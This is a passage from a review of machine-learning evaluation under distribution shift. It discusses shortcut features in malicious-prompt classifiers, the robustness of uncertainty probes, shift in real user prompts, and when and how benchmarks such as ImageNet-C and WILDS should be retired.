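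Much of the problem is a spurious correlation between a prompt's source and its label. Six of the 17 datasets contain only malicious prompts and five contain only benign ones, so a classifier can often get the label right by recognising the dataset. A separate classifier identified the dataset with 96.6% accuracy. The correlation is only part of the explanation, because accuracy at detecting malicious prompts also fell by 12.5 points on five datasets that contain both kinds.

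To find the features responsible, Fomin compares each feature's weight w_j in the full classifier with its weight w_j^(−i) when dataset i is left out:

r_j = minᵢ w_j^(−i) / w_j.

A value near 1 means that the feature matters about as much whichever dataset is missing. By this measure, 28% to 44% of the most influential features were shortcuts that depended on particular datasets. The test is strict, however, because a feature that correctly detected a kind of attack found in only one dataset could also lose its weight when that dataset was left out. Reweighting the data and other standard remedies did not close the gap, much as specialised methods rarely beat ERM on WILDS.

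### Five tests of the same probes

Studies that hold out different datasets are not comparable. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (Stacey, Orgad and colleagues, 2026) surveyed work on probes, small models that use a language model's internal states to estimate how reliable its answer is. No two papers used the same combination of OOD datasets, and 54% tested only one type of shift. Some papers had found probes robust and others had not, but because their tests differed so much, it was unclear whether the probes themselves differed.

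Stacey and colleagues therefore trained more than 2,000 probes and tested them under five conditions, keeping the number of training examples fixed. To score a probe, they discard the answers it rates most uncertain first and track the average quality of the rest. The score is 1 for the best possible order and 0 for a random one. The table covers short answers from Llama-3.1-8B.

| Probe's training data | Middle-layer probe | Last-layer probe | Attention-based probe | Answer's own probability |
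|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same dataset as the test | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| Several other datasets, including some for the same task | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.57 |
| One other dataset, same task | 0.26 | −0.12 | 0.24 | 0.57 |
| Several datasets, different task | 0.35 | −0.14 | 0.16 | 0.57 |
| One dataset, different task | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.57 |

The middle-layer and attention-based probes tie in-distribution, but the middle-layer probe does much better under the mildest shift. On out-of-distribution data, neither matches a baseline that uses the probability the language model assigned to its own answer. This baseline is not trained on labeled examples, so it has no training data to shift away from. On long answers, however, it is no better than chance, and the middle-layer probe's score also falls from 0.32 to between 0.03 and 0.12.

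The paper presents the five conditions as increasingly far from the test data, but the scores don't fall steadily. The middle-layer probe did better when trained on several datasets from a different task than on one dataset from the same task, perhaps because the variety of the training data matters as well as its similarity to the test data. The scores also depend on how answers are graded. In the mildest shift, the middle-layer probe scored 0.03 on long answers graded with an automatic measure of factual consistency and 0.14 on those graded by a language model.

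### Changes in what real users ask

The prompts people send to a deployed model also change. Seegmiller and Preum (2026) studied these changes in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, using a framework called LENS. They used WildChat, a collection of a million prompts sent between April 2023 and May 2024 by people who shared their data in exchange for free access to OpenAI models. They divided the prompts by time, place, and user group, meaning how early people started using the service and how often they wrote.

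This gave 192 pairings of training and test prompts. For each pairing, they fine-tuned one copy of a base model on the ID prompts and another, the "oracle", on prompts from the same source as the test. They trained 81 ID models in total, one for each combination of three base models and 27 ID training sets. GPT-4o then judged which copy answered the test prompts better. MAUVE, the similarity score in the table, is close to 1 for matching collections, and random samples of WildChat scored 0.96.

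| What differs between training and test | Pairings | Similarity of prompts | ID model loses | ID model wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 64 | 0.54 | 44% | 37% |
| User group | 56 | 0.61 | 87% | 2% |
| Place | 72 | 0.05 | 88% | 1% |

The paper summarises these results as "large performance drops (73% average loss)". The 73% is the average share of comparisons that the ID model lost, so it doesn't measure how much worse its answers were. For shifts over time, the oracle won only about 54% of comparisons, excluding ties, although its advantage tended to grow as the ID model's data became older. The oracle's training data also included earlier months, which probably kept the two models similar.

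The results for user groups and places are surprisingly lopsided for models that share the same pretraining. A generally better training set can't explain them, because every group served as both training source and target. The measured shift doesn't fully explain them either, since prompts from different user groups were slightly more alike than prompts from different periods. Repetition may contribute, because some heavy users sent the same template many times. An oracle could therefore have trained on near copies of the test prompts, even though the two sets didn't overlap. The place results may also partly reflect language, since one of the study's example prompts from Paris is in French, even though the study was restricted to English.

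### Images that other models find hard to match

In *OODBench*, Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026) test vision-language models, which answer questions about images, without controlling any of their training. They argue that the usual definition of OOD data is unworkable when developers keep training data secret and a model may have been trained on almost any category. They instead look for objects that a model has probably learned poorly because they are marginal to the scene or look unusual.

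The benchmark uses the matching scores of CLIP and a similar model, BLIP-2, to find OOD objects. An object counts as OOD if its score is very low or if another category scores higher. The simple set contains objects that one of the two models flags, and the hard set contains objects that both flag. After some human checking, the benchmark has about 40,000 yes-or-no questions about whether an image contains a given object. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, answered 91.95% correctly on ID data, 73.37% on the simple set and 65.13% on the hard set, where guessing would give 50%.

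These scores reveal a real weakness, since a driving system has to notice a pedestrian at the edge of the scene. But they don't show that the images were new to the model, because the images come from public datasets such as COCO, which developers often use for training. The selection also favours objects that are hard for other models to recognise, as with the split of DomainBed by CLIP's alignment scores. Lin and colleagues estimate that the training data of most open models overlap very little with comparable image–object pairs. For closed models, they rely on the drop in accuracy, which a merely harder test would also produce.

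### What carries over from WILDS

The recent designs define the shift in different ways, and most fix it relative to only one stage of training.

| Study | What counts as the shift | Training data the researchers control |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Distance in meaning from 2,000 known problems | Reinforcement learning |
| Fomin | A dataset absent from training | The classifier's |
| Stacey and colleagues | Datasets or tasks absent from training | The probe's |
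| Seegmiller and Preum | A later period, another user group or another place | Fine-tuning |
| Lin and colleagues | A poor match according to other models | None |

Tests on held-out domains carry over well to anything researchers train themselves, such as a classifier or a probe. They show whether that stage of training generalises, even if nobody knows what the pretraining data contained. Measuring the distance between training and test data can show how quickly the benefit of training fades, but the measure depends on how a particular network represents meaning. Changes in use over time are closest to what a deployed model will face, but they mix new topics with new users and new habits.

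Reporting ID and OOD scores together also remains useful. LENS has no ID scores, so it can't show whether a model answers new prompts worse than familiar ones. It shows only that a model trained on the new prompts does better on them than one that wasn't. Koh and colleagues made a similar comparison when they trained a second model partly on the test domains.

A fixed split can no longer guarantee that a language model has never seen the test domain, including for the text datasets in WILDS. Scores are also less settled because they can depend on the judge or the wording of the prompt. When Lin and colleagues asked Google's Gemini to work step by step, the gap between its in-distribution accuracy and its accuracy on the hard set shrank from 27.6 to 20.9 points.

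Even test data from after a model's pretraining cut-off may not involve a large shift, since a question written this month may closely resemble thousands of older ones.

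## How benchmarks are retired in practice, and reasons to keep them

A test set can stop being out-of-distribution (OOD) without any change to its data, so someone has to notice, decide what to do and tell the people who still use the benchmark. A 2025 proposal sets out a procedure for this, but researchers have mostly kept using the old benchmarks, sometimes for good reasons.

### When to withdraw a benchmark, and who decides

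San Joaquin and colleagues list seven grounds for deprecating a benchmark. The last column gives the remedy they suggest, if any.

| Ground | What has gone wrong | Suggested remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Saturation | Scores are close to the ceiling | – |
| Contamination | Models have memorised test data | Partial: remove leaked data or vary the questions |
| Statistical bias | Unbalanced classes reward the wrong behaviour | Partial: rebalance the data |
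| Annotation errors | Too many labels are wrong | Partial or full, depending on how many |
| Task obsolescence | Models have solved the task, or it no longer matters | Full |
| Invalidated assumptions | A simplification behind the test no longer holds | Full |
| Semantic drift | The meaning of the task or labels has changed | – |

They set no numerical thresholds and expect precedents to refine the list, much as in case law.

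The procedure for retiring a benchmark has three steps. First, the assessors track scores over time, read published criticism, consult users and decide which parts of the benchmark are still valid. Next, they write a report that gives their reasons, a timetable, any alternatives and advice on how to interpret past scores. Finally, they notify users, preferably where the benchmark first appeared and with a visible mark like the one on a retracted paper.

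A sample deprecation report for SWE-bench, which tests whether models can fix real software problems, describes real flaws in the benchmark, though the deprecation itself is invented. The report cites a review that filtered out 68.3% of the tasks, recommends the resulting version and gives users six months to switch. It also warns that past scores are no longer valid for comparison, so even a "partial" deprecation can discard all of a benchmark's earlier results.

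Ideally, a benchmark's makers would start the deprecation process, because they know the benchmark best. But some makers have run out of money or moved on to other work, and users may be better judges of whether an assumption still holds. San Joaquin and colleagues therefore propose that government agencies, industry consortia and public-interest groups could also publish lists of deprecated benchmarks. The makers could appeal or offer a repaired version, and independent experts would review the decisions. For research models, conferences could discourage the use of listed benchmarks.

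The people best placed to start retiring a benchmark often have little reason to. A company that leads on a benchmark gains nothing by discrediting it, and a new benchmark breaks the continuity of leaderboards and can undercut earlier claims. Benchmark authors may also want to protect their past work, tools and reputations. San Joaquin and colleagues draw these motives from earlier literature and don't measure how strong they are. Researchers who publish a new benchmark have the opposite incentive, since they benefit when people stop trusting the old one, and this is a good reason to have independent reviewers.

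San Joaquin and colleagues expect benchmarks to be easier to replace than other datasets, because current models can usually be evaluated on a new benchmark without further training. This is true of ImageNet-C but not of WILDS, which includes training data, so replacing a WILDS dataset means retraining every model in the comparison.

### The criteria applied to ImageNet-C

ImageNet-C is partly saturated. Scores have levelled off on a simplified version with 16 classes, but the full benchmark still separates some strong models from weaker ones.

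Critics have not found contamination in the sense of memorised test data. In the LAION-C study, Li and colleagues searched web data for corruptions like those in the test images, not for copies of the images.

Statistical bias isn't a problem for the classes, since ImageNet's validation set has 50 photos of each. The mix of corruptions is harder to defend. Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as a model's expected accuracy,

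E over c ~ C of P(f(c(x)) = y),

where the corruptions c should occur about as often as they do in the world. But their score gives all 15 types equal weight, so impulse noise, which can come from bit errors, counts as much as JPEG compression. Anyone who knows which corruptions to expect can reweight the separate scores without withdrawing anything.

ImageNet-C inherits any labelling errors in ImageNet. These errors lower accuracy on clean photos too, so they partly cancel out when researchers measure how much corruption reduces accuracy. The task is still relevant because people still take blurred photos and compress images, and there is no sign that the meaning of the labels has changed enough to matter.

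The remaining assumption is that the corruptions are new to the model. Hendrycks and Dietterich wanted to measure robustness to "novel corruptions". They let researchers add any training data, but discourage training on the test corruptions and ask anyone who does so to report it. These rules were all easy to follow in 2019. Today, a developer who trains on web images is using permitted data, but that data probably includes blur, noise and compression, and the developer may not know how much.

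San Joaquin and colleagues would typically deprecate a benchmark fully when an assumption fails, but with ImageNet-C the assumption fails only for some models. They also recommend separate lists for different contexts, which supports a narrower decision to stop treating ImageNet-C as an OOD test for models trained on web images or undisclosed data, but keep it for networks trained on ImageNet alone. Even this decision rests on incomplete evidence about the effect of exposure.

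Li and colleagues have in effect done much of the assessment and reporting by explaining the problem, limiting their objection to web-trained models and offering a replacement. Notification is the weak step. For example, *Never compromise with vulnerabilities*, a 2025 survey of AI governance, describes the LAION-C objection in its text, but its table of common robustness benchmarks, which includes ImageNetV2 and ImageNet-R, has no column for whether a test is still valid or for which models.

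### Old tests in new papers

Withdrawn datasets also often stay in use. Longjohn, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking*, report that machine learning has no standard process for deprecating datasets. They cite a case study of six prominent withdrawals, three of which came without explanation, and note that peer-reviewed papers have continued to use withdrawn data. Withdrawal notices can also stop reaching readers when the site that hosts them closes. The website Papers with Code marked Tiny Images, a collection of 80 million small web images, as retracted because of offensive content. The site closed in July 2025, according to Coursera, although its data remain public.

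Nobody has withdrawn the ImageNet-era tests, and papers from 2026 still use them. *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (Ponnock, 2026) uses ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNetV2 to study small vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and have attention maps that record which patches influence which. Earlier work had found that a network trained to copy another network's attention maps was nearly as accurate as one fine-tuned from the other network's weights, but less robust.

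Ponnock measured robustness as OOD accuracy divided by in-distribution (ID) accuracy, and concludes that, at this small scale, much of the gap in robustness came from stopping training too early. After full training, the gap fell below 0.01 in two of three runs. The ratio also rose with training time, but that trend reverses under Taori and colleagues' definition of effective robustness. The comparisons at equal ID accuracy are safer because both definitions rank the models identically there.

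The old tests suit this experiment because Ponnock trained all the networks on photos from 100 ImageNet classes, and drawings were largely new to them. However, ImageNet-A includes only 15 of those classes and ImageNet-R only 19.

*CLIMP* (Shabtay, Zimerman and colleagues, 2026) uses the same four tests and ImageNet-O, a set of photos chosen to fool ImageNet networks. It replaces the transformers in CLIP with Mamba, a network that reads its input as a sequence and carries a running summary forward. Its two versions average 35.2% and 34.8%, compared with 33.2% for the best transformer trained on the same captioned images. On ImageNet-O, CLIMP also beats a CLIP model trained on a dataset 167 times larger. Shabtay and colleagues take this as a sign that a network's design can matter more for OOD robustness than the amount of training data.

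The scores give limited support to that conclusion. The comparison with the larger dataset uses only ImageNet-O. ImageNet-O also accounts for nearly all of one version's lead over the best transformer, since both models average roughly 31.5% on the other four tests. The models share training data, so exposure to drawings probably doesn't explain the differences between the designs. But the training images come from the web and probably include drawings, so good scores on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch don't establish out-of-distribution robustness.

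### WILDS without its leaderboard

The maintainers of WILDS have kept its tests available, but they write in the README that they no longer actively maintain the leaderboard. They give no reason and don't say which datasets are still useful for which models.

The WILDS data have outlasted CodaLab, the service for sharing data and experiments where the team first hosted them. In 2026, *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* used an unofficial copy of Camelyon17 because CodaLab could not be reached. The copy's split sizes matched the official ones exactly, which is reassuring but doesn't prove that every image and label is the same.

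In *Dataset downloads*, an undated notice, the WILDS team explains that CodaLab has closed and that the data are now on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets. The contents, splits and evaluation protocols are unchanged, and the new collection includes checksums for verifying files. OGB-MolPCBA stays with its original host. The team also moved Waterbirds, CelebA and DomainNet, so some of the older benchmarks that WILDS was meant to complement are now hosted alongside it.

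The new collection omits some older releases, so scores from the first months of WILDS may be impossible to check without a local copy of the data. The trained baseline models are now less prominent. An earlier README, preserved in a spring 2025 record from Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source software, directed readers to CodaLab for trained weights and exact commands. The current README points to the datasets and configuration files instead, so anyone who wants to examine a 2021 baseline in a new way may have to train it again.

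### The case for keeping old benchmarks

Keeping an old benchmark lets researchers compare results over time. Hendrycks and Dietterich wanted a fixed set of corruptions partly to prevent changing criteria and cherry-picked results. Because they divide every network's errors by AlexNet's, a score from 2026 is on the same scale as one from 2019. The WILDS team likewise kept the labelled data and metrics unchanged in version 2.0 so that earlier results would stay directly comparable. A benchmark that replaces its examples every year loses some of this comparability.

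Keeping a dataset available doesn't guarantee that scores on it are comparable. Longjohn and colleagues describe how several versions of Iris, a small dataset of flower measurements, circulated for years with different values for some flowers. Many published scores on Iris are therefore not strictly comparable. Clear version numbers would have prevented this with almost no effort.

Synthetic benchmarks also let researchers change one thing at a time. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) trains a network on clean CIFAR-10 photos, then tests it on a mixture of 90% clean photos and 10% photos with severely altered contrast. The researchers know which images changed, how and by how much. The paper's other experiment mixes images from two Camelyon17 hospitals, which may differ in several ways at once. The hospital experiment is closer to real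 use, but the contrast experiment is much better for finding out why a method fails. A newer dataset with an equally simple change would have the same advantage, so this supports keeping synthetic tests in general as well as CIFAR-10-C.

Computing time matters to small laboratories. The WILDS team estimates that one ERM run on a single graphics processor takes between 2 hours (Camelyon17 and GlobalWheat) and 15 hours (OGB-MolPCBA). One run on each of the ten datasets takes about 67 hours in total, whereas training the CLIP models in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* took about 8,000 hours. Camelyon17 is quick to run, but the team advises against developing a method on it alone because its test scores vary so much between runs.

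Saving compute is a weaker reason to keep ImageNet-C. It contains 75 corrupted versions of each of 50,000 photos, or 3.75 million test images, almost 29 times as many as its replacement, LAION-C. Neither benchmark requires training a new network, so LAION-C takes less compute to run.

The strongest reason to keep the older tests is that they remain valid for models whose training data researchers control. For example, *Learning domain-invariant features through channel-level sparsification for Out-Of Distribution Generalization* (2026) uses networks trained from scratch on Camelyon17 and iWildCam to avoid bias from pretraining. This means the network has not seen data from the test hospital before it is tested. However, the results may not carry over to the pretrained models that a hospital would probably use. Such experiments are best for studying how generalisation works, and a hospital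 choosing a model would still need to test the one it plans to use.

### Options short of withdrawal

The least disruptive option is to keep a benchmark but limit the claims people base on it. In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) argue that benchmarks are specific and finite, while the claims researchers base on them are often much broader. They don't deny that benchmarks are useful.

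Some researchers already use a benchmark's data without presenting their results as leaderboard entries. *Scalable Bayesian Gaussian Process Classification for Cancer Histopathology* (2026) uses the official Camelyon17 splits with features from Phikon, a pretrained pathology model, and states that its results are not intended as a standard WILDS leaderboard submission. Readers can then judge the classifier without mistaking its score for that of a model trained only on data from three hospitals. This works only if authors disclose the pretraining, and the caveat is easily lost when someone copies the score into a table.

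Re-splitting a benchmark changes what it tests. One approach keeps DomainBed's existing photos but divides them by how well CLIP already recognises them, then concentrates on those it recognises poorly. OODSelect looks for subsets on which models that perform better in-distribution perform worse. Both methods can reveal failures that an average score hides. But a split chosen using one set of models may not suit later ones, and its scores are not comparable with those on the whole dataset, so a new split needs a new name and version number.

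Researchers can also report results on the existing split in more detail. *Benefit of Structured Representations* (2026) compares an ordinary image network with one that builds in symmetry under quarter-turns. On Camelyon17, the second network is 2.25 points more accurate overall and does better on nine of the ten test slides. The breakdown by slide matters because the test has so few independent slides. The same overall lead would be much less convincing if it came from one unusual slide.

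A saturated benchmark can still serve as a regression check, a test that a new model hasn't lost an ability the old one had. High scores even help here. With n independent test images, the standard error of an accuracy p is

√(p(1 − p)/n).

For 10,000 images, the standard error of accuracy is 0.46 percentage points at 70% accuracy but only 0.14 at 98%, so a small loss is easier to detect near the ceiling. Researchers could report a check for such losses as passed or failed and leave it out of the average that ranks methods. This would suit PACS, where a fine-tuning method slightly reduced CLIP's accuracy on images it already recognised well, but not iWildCam2020, where the best scores are still low and improvements are still informative.

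The remaining option is to decide in advance when a benchmark should expire. San Joaquin and colleagues recommend releasing each benchmark with a deprecation plan that at least provides for archiving the data and code, and they cite earlier work which argues that evaluations should specify the circumstances that would end their use. Setting the condition before anyone has a leading score to defend would weaken the incentive to keep using a flawed benchmark. Outsiders must also be able to check whether the condition has been met. The right rule for ImageNet-C would be to retire it once models train on similar images, but outsiders could not apply that rule to a model whose training data is secret.

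Scores are easier to check. Li and colleagues fine-tuned a network on LAION-C's distortions and regard its accuracy as an upper bound that no ordinary model should be expected to reach. Each distortion could be retired once an ordinary model reaches its bound. For stickers, the bound is 67.4% and the best ordinary model scored 53.4%. For the luminance checkerboard, the bound is 97.8%, but the best ordinary model had already scored 98.6%. This rule would have retired the checkerboard on the day of release and kept the other five distortions.
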